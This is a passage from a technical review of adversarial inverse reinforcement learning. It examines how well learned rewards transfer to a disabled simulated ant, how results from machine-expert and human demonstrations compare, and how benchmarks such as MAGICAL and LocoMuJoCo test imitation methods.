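5. If this holds across all states, h = V + c for some constant c, and g = r + (1 − γ)c.

The last step needs what Fu and colleagues call the decomposability condition, which requires every state to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

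The three-state world fails this condition. A and B are linked because S can lead to both, but no state can lead to both S and A. Every policy visits S on every second step, so AIRL could add 5 to the reward for S without affecting the old behaviour. If a change then let the learner stay in S, a policy trained on that reward would stay there forever and never visit A.

Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments can satisfy the condition, though they don't prove it for Ant. MuJoCo's dynamics are also close to deterministic. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply to Ant, because its true reward includes a penalty on the torques and so depends on the action as well as the state.

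The constant can also matter when a fall ends the episode, as in the standard Ant task. A large negative constant would then bias the robot towards ending the episode by falling.

Fu and colleagues first tested the idea in random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent earned a reward only for acting in one state. When the reward term g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal even after they drew new transitions. A policy trained on a state-action reward did only slightly better than a random policy in the new world.

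### The disabled ant

Fu and colleagues learned a reward from an ant running forward, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The healthy ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face the direction of travel and crawl with its hind legs.

The table gives mean scores over five runs.

| What the disabled ant received | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward from AIRL, state-only | 130.3 |
| Reward from GAN-GCL, state-only | −43.4 |
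| Reward from GAN-GCL, state-action | −44.8 |
| Policy from GAIL, no new training | −58.8 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

Fu and colleagues report that the ant failed to move forward at all with any of the alternatives to the state-only AIRL reward. The most informative of these alternatives is AIRL with a state-action reward, because it differs from the state-only version only in letting the reward term g depend on the action as well as the state.

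GAN-GCL's failure is weaker evidence because it had already done badly on the unmodified ant. GAIL's score is for a policy that never trained on the new body. The score confirms that the old gait fails, but comparing it with AIRL's isn't fair because AIRL's reward was used to train a new policy.

These scores can't come from the standard Ant reward with episodes of 1,000 steps, because an ant that stood still would collect about 1,000 from the upright bonus, three times as much as the ant trained on the true reward. The disabled ant's task probably has no such bonus. Standing still would then score about zero, slightly better than the failed methods. If Fu and colleagues' healthy ant had no bonus either, standing still would also score far less than the 0.67 calculated earlier for their ordinary imitation test.

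### Did the reward fail, or only the retraining?

AIRL's appendix suggests another reason a learned reward might fail on a new body. Fu and colleagues explain that a reward from the end of training is often hard to optimise from scratch, because it fits the latest policy's behaviour and can "forget" the signal it gave earlier policies. For example, an ant near the end of training may no longer fall, so the discriminator is no longer trained on falls and its output for a falling ant can drift. A new policy, which falls constantly at first, would then get poor guidance.

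To reduce this effect, Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. They don't report what happens when a new policy trains on the same reward with a healthy ant. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a low score on the disabled ant comes from the change of body or from the difficulty of retraining. Retraining on AIRL's rewards failed in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, so the second explanation is realistic.

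### A reward with one useful weight

According to the appendix, g was a linear function, a weighted sum of its inputs, while h was a two-layer neural network. A linear g suits this task well if its inputs include forward velocity, because one large positive weight on that input is enough to bring it close to the true reward.

The standard Ant observation includes forward velocity. Ni and colleagues, who reused Fu and colleagues' code, describe their ant as a slightly modified version of the standard one, so its observation probably includes velocity too. However, neither paper lists what the observation contains.

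A linear g also prevents AIRL from learning many wrong rewards that a method with a more flexible reward could learn. It can't represent a reward for running at exactly the expert's speed, because that reward would have to rise up to that speed and fall beyond it. It also can't represent a reward given only for poses that match the expert's.

A wrong weight on a joint's velocity would do little harm, because that velocity averages to about zero over a full stride and the weight hardly changes the total reward. A wrong weight on the direction the torso faces could matter more. The healthy ant runs sideways, and a reward that favoured the healthy ant's orientation would discourage the disabled ant from turning. This might explain part of the gap between 130.3 and 315.5, though Fu and colleagues don't report the weights.

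### Adding the cost of effort

A state-only reward can't include Ant's penalty on torque. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) argue in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is why AIRL does only half as well as it could. In their experiments, the ant trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

Their method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on the action and replaces h with an estimate of empowerment. A state's empowerment is how much the robot's next action influences the state that follows. To estimate it, EAIRL trains a network to predict which action led from one state to the next. EAIRL also uses the estimate when training the policy, to keep the policy from fitting the demonstrations too narrowly.

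Qureshi and colleagues tested learned rewards on an ant with two disabled front legs, and ran an ordinary imitation test on a healthy ant. The table gives mean scores over five runs, with the share of the expert's score in brackets. The expert for each body is a policy trained on the true reward.

| Method | Healthy ant, policy trained with the reward | Disabled ant, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only | 271 (0.29) | 176 (0.41) |
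| AIRL, state-action | 646 (0.69) | 46 (0.11) |
| EAIRL, state-action | 641 (0.69) | 348 (0.81) |
| Expert | 935 | 433 |

EAIRL and state-action AIRL tied on the healthy ant, but EAIRL scored more than seven times as much on the disabled ant. As in Fu and colleagues' experiments, state-only AIRL did worse than state-action AIRL in the ordinary test, but its reward was more useful on the new body.

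The missing torque penalty can't be the whole explanation, because state-action AIRL could have learned that penalty too, and its reward worked worst of all. Most of EAIRL's lead over state-action AIRL must come from something else in EAIRL, presumably the empowerment term.

Fu and colleagues also proved that a reward must be state-only to work under all possible dynamics. EAIRL's success doesn't contradict this theorem, because the theorem assumes that the true reward is state-only, and Ant's true reward depends on the action. That true reward is by definition the right one for a disabled ant too. A learned reward can safely include a penalty for effort, but it causes problems when it also includes the old expert's preferences between actions.

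### When the old policy still works

*oIRL* (2020) tests two other modified ants, one with all its legs doubled in length and one with a single leg shortened. The paper's method extends AIRL by dividing the policy into two or four "options", sub-policies that each run for several steps and have their own reward.

On the ant with one short leg, AIRL scored 134.3, the two-option method 122.6 and the four-option method 167.1, compared with 335.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. On the long-legged ant, the three methods scored between −11.6 and 4.7, compared with 142.9 for the policy trained on the true reward. The paper states that its method beat AIRL in both experiments, but on the ant with one short leg only the four-option version did.

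According to its description of the procedure, *oIRL* moves the trained policy to the new body without retraining. Its scores are therefore evidence about how well a gait works on a damaged body, not about the learned reward. This means that AIRL's 40% on the short-legged ant does not replicate Fu and colleagues' 41%, although the two figures are close.

Researchers also need to test the old policy on the changed body. With one leg shortened, the old AIRL policy still got 40% of the available score. If a new policy trained on a learned reward had also scored 40%, training might only have recovered the old gait.

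### f-IRL on the disabled ant

Ni and colleagues repeated the disabled-ant test with f-IRL and with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL). Both methods used a neural network for a state-only reward and trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC). New policies trained on the disabled ant scored 141.1 with f-IRL's reward and 145.5 with MaxEnt IRL's. A more flexible reward can therefore do about as well on this test as AIRL's linear one.

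Ni and colleagues ran AIRL as well but couldn't match its published performance. They copied its score of 130.3 from Fu and colleagues, along with the score for the true reward. The comparison has several weaknesses:

- The score of 315.5 for the true reward comes from TRPO. SAC might have earned more from the true reward, in which case f-IRL's 141.1 is a smaller share of what was possible than the 45% it appears to be.
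- The results table lists GAIL's transferred policy at −29.9. That is Fu and colleagues' score for a maze, and their score for the ant was −58.8.
- The paper gives the number of demonstrations as 16 in one place and 32 in another, and reports no spread between runs.

In an appendix, Ni and colleagues report 232.5 for f-IRL with up to 50 demonstrations and conclude that it beats the other methods by a large margin. But 232.5 is the score of f-IRL's best run, while the AIRL score beside it is an average over five runs. The main result, 141.1, is too close to 130.3 and 145.5 to show that any of the three rewards is better.

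Ni and colleagues provide a rough version of the comparison that AIRL's test lacked, by retraining on the standard Ant with its body unchanged. There, f-IRL reached 82% of the expert's return and the older method reached 79%. On the disabled ant, they reached 45% and 46%. The ants and the reference scores differ between the two experiments, so the drop is only approximate, but it suggests that most of the loss came from the change of body.

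### Which algorithm to use at each stage

AIRL gained a poor reputation after 2017. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) list seven papers that report weak imitation by AIRL and three that report poor transfer even with SAC. They argue that these papers used the wrong algorithm for at least one stage. They instead use PPO while AIRL learns the reward, then SAC to train a new policy on the changed robot.

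Zhang and colleagues tested it on the disabled ant and on an ant with legs twice the usual length, using five random seeds. They report that the new policies performed nearly as well as policies trained with SAC on the true reward. Using SAC in the first stage gave poor results no matter which algorithm trained the new policy. The paper presents these results only as learning curves, so it gives no number to compare with 130.3.

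Zhang and colleagues also saved the reward at five random moments between 9 and 10 million training steps, and again at 10 million, and report good results on the new bodies with all six versions. This is some evidence that the results don't depend on a lucky stopping point, though all six versions come from the last tenth of training.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation for SAC's failure is less convincing. They prove that SAC's bonus for random actions can leave an extra term in the learned reward that depends on the old policy, but they assume the expert maximised the true reward without such a bonus. The extra term would cancel if the expert had maximised the same bonus, as Fu and colleagues assume in their proof. Ni and colleagues also used SAC to learn their rewards, which transferred about as well as AIRL's original one.

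Another possible cause is that AIRL's training reward already contains a bonus for random actions, the −log π term, and SAC would add a second one.

It's also unclear which reward Zhang and colleagues moved to the new body. Their printed algorithm uses log D − log(1 − D), which contains h and the policy term as well as g. The h terms are ordinary shaping and shouldn't change the best policy on any body. But if the policy term came from the old ant, it would reward actions that the old policy rarely took. If their program used this formula, its success isn't a clean test of Fu and colleagues' claim about g.

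Zhang and colleagues also argue that the linked-states condition is not enough when transitions are random. In their example, a state leads with equal probability to itself or to either of two dead ends. All three states are linked, but if the learner can't influence where it goes, its behaviour can't show which dead end is better. The example matters less for the running robots, because the torques almost fully determine the next state.

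### How demanding is "move forward"?

The disabled ant is a harder test than the usual one because a policy can't pass by repeating the old gait. It also rules out rewards for the expert's poses or torques. But the goal is as simple as before, and forward velocity probably has the same place in the observation on both bodies. The learned reward only has to carry over the goal of moving forward, which can be expressed as a single number.

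The test also can't distinguish a reward for speed from a reward for matching the expert's speed. In Qureshi and colleagues' experiment, the best policy on the disabled ant scored less than half as much as the healthy expert, so the disabled ant almost certainly never reaches the expert's speed. Both rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour, as on the steep slope in the earlier example. They would lead to different behaviour if the ant had motors strong enough to outrun the expert.

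None of these papers reports the obvious baseline, a policy trained without demonstrations on a hand-written reward equal to forward velocity. If that policy scored about 315 on Fu and colleagues' disabled ant, AIRL's 130.3 would be a poor result on an easy problem. If it scored about 130, the missing torque penalty would explain most of the gap, as Qureshi and colleagues believe.

*ConTraIRL* changes the goal along with the dynamics, which makes the test harder because a reward for running forward is no longer enough to pass.

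## Do results from these tasks carry over to human demonstrators and harder tasks?

Only some results from the MuJoCo locomotion tasks carry over to human demonstrators and harder tasks. In a large study at Google, the settings that worked best with demonstrations from machine experts were not the best for human demonstrations. Several methods that outperform others on the locomotion tasks also lose that advantage on harder tasks.

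### Why a machine expert is easier to copy

*Learning human behaviors from motion capture* (2017) points out that the learner in Ho and Ermon's experiments had the same architecture as the expert. Some setting of the learner's weights therefore reproduces the expert exactly.

Human demonstrators stop to think, do the same job in several ways and act on things they remember, while the learner's policy normally receives only the current observation. Suppose a person whose hand is next to a door handle waits for nine timesteps and reaches for the handle on the tenth. The most common recorded action in that state is to do nothing, so a policy that always picks the most common action would never open the door.

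The locomotion tasks are also hard for people to demonstrate. To control Hopper directly, a person would have to choose three torques 125 times per second. Comparisons between human and machine demonstrators therefore tend to use other tasks.

### Google's study of design choices

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built a single adversarial learner with more than 50 adjustable design choices, such as the reward formula, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the inputs to the discriminator. They trained more than 500,000 agents with different combinations of these choices.

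The experiments used the four running robots, Humanoid, and three tasks from the Adroit suite, in which a simulated five-fingered hand must turn a pen to a target orientation, open a door or hammer a nail. Machine experts demonstrated all eight tasks, and people also demonstrated the door and hammer tasks, giving ten task-demonstrator pairs. For each pair, the learner received 11 trajectories, thinned in the usual way.

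In the first round, Orsini and colleagues drew 12,083 random combinations of settings and trained an agent with each one on all ten pairs. They dropped the options that clearly did badly, then drew 25,334 combinations from the remaining options. Most of their conclusions come from this second round. To judge an option, they took the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it. This is roughly the score a researcher could expect from trying 13 random combinations of the other settings and keeping the best.

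Each agent's score is its normalised return averaged over ten points during training, which approximates the area under its learning curve. An agent that stayed at 0 for the first half of training and at 1 for the second half would score 0.5, so the measure favours methods that learn quickly.

On the running tasks, many combinations worked. About a tenth of the agents in the second round finished with a normalised score of at least 0.90 on Ant, and the top tenth scored higher on the other three robots. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, but the best way to rescale them differed between robots. The −log π term in AIRL's discriminator lowered scores, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic (SAC). This fits Zhang and colleagues' advice not to use SAC while AIRL is learning its reward.

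### Human and machine demonstrations compared

The table shows which choices worked best for each kind of demonstrator. The human results come only from the door and hammer tasks.

| Design choice | Machine demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | log D − log(1 − D), from AIRL | −log(1 − D), from GAIL |
| Showing actions to the discriminator | helps on most tasks | hurts |
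| Regularising the discriminator | helps less | helps more |
| Size of the discriminator | matters little unless very small | smaller is clearly better |
| Learning rate of the discriminator | higher | lower |

Regularisation here means any technique that keeps the discriminator from fitting its data too closely. Orsini and colleagues suggest that a discriminator overfits more easily to a human demonstrator's quirks than to a trained policy's. Smaller networks and lower learning rates would also limit this overfitting.

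They suspect that the length of the recordings explains the result for actions. The human demonstrators decided when they had finished, and some took more than 200 steps, whereas the learner's episodes always last 200. The learner may therefore have to make a similar movement at a different speed, which takes different actions. A discriminator that sees the actions could penalise the learner for these differences even if the movement is good.

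Their explanation for the reward formulas involves two measures of the difference between the learner and the expert. Let π and E be how often the learner and the expert visit each state, and let M be the average of the two. If the discriminator is perfect and all episodes have the same length, AIRL's formula minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence and GAIL's minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

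KL(π‖E) = Σ π log(π/E)

JS(π, E) = ½ KL(π‖M) + ½ KL(E‖M)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if the learner ever visits a state that the expert never visits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. Suppose the learner spends a quarter of its time in states that no human recording contains, and otherwise matches the human perfectly. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.10. When the discriminator is nearly certain in those states, AIRL's formula gives a very large penalty and GAIL's gives a reward close to zero. GAIL's milder response probably helps when the learner cannot match the human exactly.

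### How strong is the evidence about human data?

Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw general conclusions from two environments. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they suggest that artificial demonstrations "are not a good proxy for human data".

The human demonstrations are also of lower quality. Their reference return is 796 on the door task, compared with 2,882 for the machine expert. On the hammer task, the returns are 3,071 and 12,794, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some of the human attempts failed. Poor or uneven machine demonstrations might change the best settings in the same way. Researchers could check this by cutting recordings of the machine expert to different lengths and seeing whether GAIL's formula then does better than AIRL's.

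The gap in quality also makes the normalised scores misleading, because each kind of demonstrator has its own scale. The table puts the second round's final scores for both kinds of demonstrator on the machine expert's scale.

| Score needed to be in | Door, machine | Door, human | Hammer, machine | Hammer, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the top 10% of agents | 0.72 | 0.07 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| the top 5% | 0.91 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.29 |
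| the top 1% | 1.04 | 0.66 | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| first place | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.45 | 1.42 |

The best agents trained on human data did almost as well as the best trained on machine data, but good agents were much rarer with human data. Human demonstrations therefore seem to make good settings harder to find, without much lowering the best possible result. This can still be a serious obstacle in practice, because picking the best of 25,334 agents requires the true reward.

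On the human demonstrators' own scale, the best hammer agent scored 5.55, so it was clearly doing something that its demonstrators did not.

### Changing the setting after the demonstrations

Researchers usually test a running robot in the same setting where they recorded the expert. Toyer, Shah and colleagues argue in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020) that this rewards exact reproduction and gives little evidence of whether the learner has understood what the demonstrator wanted. They also note that the goal in most of Gym's MuJoCo tasks is just to run forward.

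MAGICAL has eight tasks in which a robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace, usually pushing coloured blocks. People demonstrate each task from one fixed arrangement. The benchmark then tests the policy in that arrangement and in altered ones, for example with the objects moved or recoloured. A robot that does nothing scores 0 and a perfect demonstrator scores 1.

Toyer and colleagues trained behavioural cloning and GAIL on ten demonstrations per task, using images as observations. The table gives mean scores over the tasks and five random seeds.

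| Method | Original arrangement | Objects moved slightly | Objects moved at random | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

GAIL lost more than two thirds of its score when the objects moved at random. In one task, the robot has to find and push out the block whose colour doesn't match the region around it. The trained robots drove through a similar forward arc wherever they started. Such a policy can look competent if every test starts from the demonstrated arrangement, which is one reason Li and colleagues call for more varied starting states.

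GAIL did better than cloning in the original arrangement but worse with new colours, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the test. GAIL also relied on random distortions of the training images, such as rotations and colour changes. Without them, it scored 0.44 in the original arrangement.

The MAGICAL results are for policies that receive no further training after the change, whereas the disabled-ant test trains a new policy on the learned reward. Low MAGICAL scores therefore show that the policies generalise poorly, but a reward learned from the same demonstrations might still be useful.

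### Motion capture, muscles and missing information

The first version of *LocoMuJoCo*, from 2023, also tests locomotion but uses more realistic bodies and data. It has 24 tasks on 11 bodies: the humanoid robots Atlas and Talos, a four-legged robot, and two models of the human body, one with motors at its joints and one with muscles, in four sizes each.

Many of the demonstrations are motion capture recordings of people. These show how the body moved but not what the muscles did, so they contain no actions for behavioural cloning to copy. A robot such as Atlas also has different proportions from the person, so it can't reproduce the movement exactly. Some tasks hide information from the policy, such as the weight the robot is carrying or the size of the human body.

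The 2023 paper gives no scores for its baseline methods, but *RILe* (Albaba, Christen and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method with older ones on the benchmark. Out of a maximum of 1,000, GAIL scored 793 on Atlas and 442 on Talos, while AIRL scored 301 and 102. IQ-Learn, which had reached at least 93% of the expert's return on all four running tasks, scored 31 on Atlas.

IQ-Learn's collapse may have more to do with the settings than with the method. *LocoMuJoCo* includes IQ-Learn among baselines it describes as capable of "reasonable solutions". Albaba and colleagues were also introducing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune the older ones. AIRL's low scores fit better with its uneven results on the running tasks.

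Better data do not guarantee a better measure of imitation. For Talos, the 2023 version scores the learner by how much its centre-of-mass velocity differs from the expert's. Unlike the Gym reward, this score penalises running too fast, but it still leaves out most of the movement. The paper calls measuring the quality of imitation an open problem.

The 2026 version of *LocoMuJoCo* adds three distances between trajectories, computed for 11 quantities such as joint positions. One of them, dynamic time warping, lines up two movements before comparing them, so it can match the same movement performed at a different pace. In a test on the H1 humanoid, GAIL did clearly worse than a policy trained to track the recorded motion directly. Such distances favour the tracking policy, however, because it is trained on a similar measure.

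### What recent papers use

Some papers, including *BiCQL-ML* and *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025), still rely on the old tasks. The second paper compares its method with behavioral cloning and GAIL.

Other papers add harder tasks. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* includes four robotics tasks and a study of real animal behaviour. Training needed ten expert trajectories instead of one to converge on the task of turning a pen with the Adroit hand. Yang and colleagues add a maze. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026), on planning from recorded data, adds a kitchen with a robot arm and mazes, where a robot has to choose a route as well as control its movement. It describes HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d as mainly a test of "short-horizon control",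 because small errors can quickly upset the robot's gait.

*Manipulate as Human* (2025) uses video clips of people to teach a robot arm to use tools instead of teaching a robot to run. Its discriminator scores whether the arm moves like a person, and a separate reward, designed for the task, specifies the goal. The method therefore doesn't need to infer the goal from the demonstrations, which makes it less relevant to inverse reinforcement learning, where inferring the goal is the aim.

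### Do the rankings change?

Results on the MuJoCo tasks did not carry over to the Adroit hand tasks in *TROFI* (2025), which learns a reward from ranked recordings and then trains a policy without a simulator. The new method did best on MuJoCo, but plain behavioural cloning did best on Adroit. Cloning also beat a learner that had the true reward, so a poor learned reward can't be the whole explanation. The reinforcement learning step was probably the weak point on Adroit.

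*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) introduces ILDE, a method that adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. ILDE did exceptionally well in video games. It also led on MuJoCo, but by a smaller margin, possibly because seeking novelty suits the games better. On Walker2d, ILDE's mean return was 998, against 997 for an older curiosity-based method. A walker would earn about as much by standing still, so neither average is evidence of successful running. Returns varied widely between seeds, though, so some runs must have done better than the average.

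The ranking of methods can also carry over. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested a version of GAIL designed for data of mixed quality. They used three running robots and made the poor demonstrations themselves, either by recording half-trained policies or by adding noise to an expert's actions. The new version beat ordinary GAIL on all three robots.

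They then used ten human demonstrations of a robot arm fitting a nut onto a peg, and counted only three as optimal. The new method again did best, ahead of four others. This is encouraging evidence that machine-made flaws can substitute for human ones, but it comes from one human task and from the developers of the winning method.

Rankings can change because of how much each method was tuned, as may be the case for IQ-Learn on Atlas, or because of a part of the method unrelated to imitation, as in *TROFI*. Difficulty alone can matter too, as in the comparison of MB-AIL and OPT-AIL on Humanoid.

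### The case for keeping the old tasks

Researchers usually defend the running tasks on the grounds that they need little compute, are reproducible and have a known reward. The low compute requirement made it practical for Orsini and colleagues to train hundreds of thousands of agents, although the Adroit tasks in the same study were also simulated. This advantage is shrinking as simulators improve. The 2026 version of *LocoMuJoCo* can simulate up to 730,000 steps per second on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 25 million steps that Ho and Ermon gave GAIL on each running task would take 34 seconds, excluding network training.

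Shared code makes the tasks easier to reproduce. The *imitation* paper publishes its settings and reports the returns of the random policy, the expert and each method over five seeds. But AIRL's results on Ant work out to a normalised score of 0.09 in that paper and 0.98 in the library's later benchmark summary. The two use different experts and probably different settings. A researcher can repeat either experiment, but neither result reliably shows how well AIRL works on Ant.

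A known reward is valuable, but Adroit also has one, and MAGICAL has a scoring function for each task. Motion capture data usually come without a known reward, so researchers who want demonstrations of human movement must use a less direct measure of success.

Researchers can also keep the same robots and give them a less obvious goal, which takes no extra computation to simulate. In one HalfCheetah task from *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each step above 4 metres per second has a one in ten chance of a 70-point penalty. Above that limit the penalty averages 7 points per step, so going faster raises the average reward only if the cheetah can exceed about 11 metres per second. For an expert that can't run that fast, the best plan is to stay just below the limit, and a method that had learned only to reward speed would get a low score.
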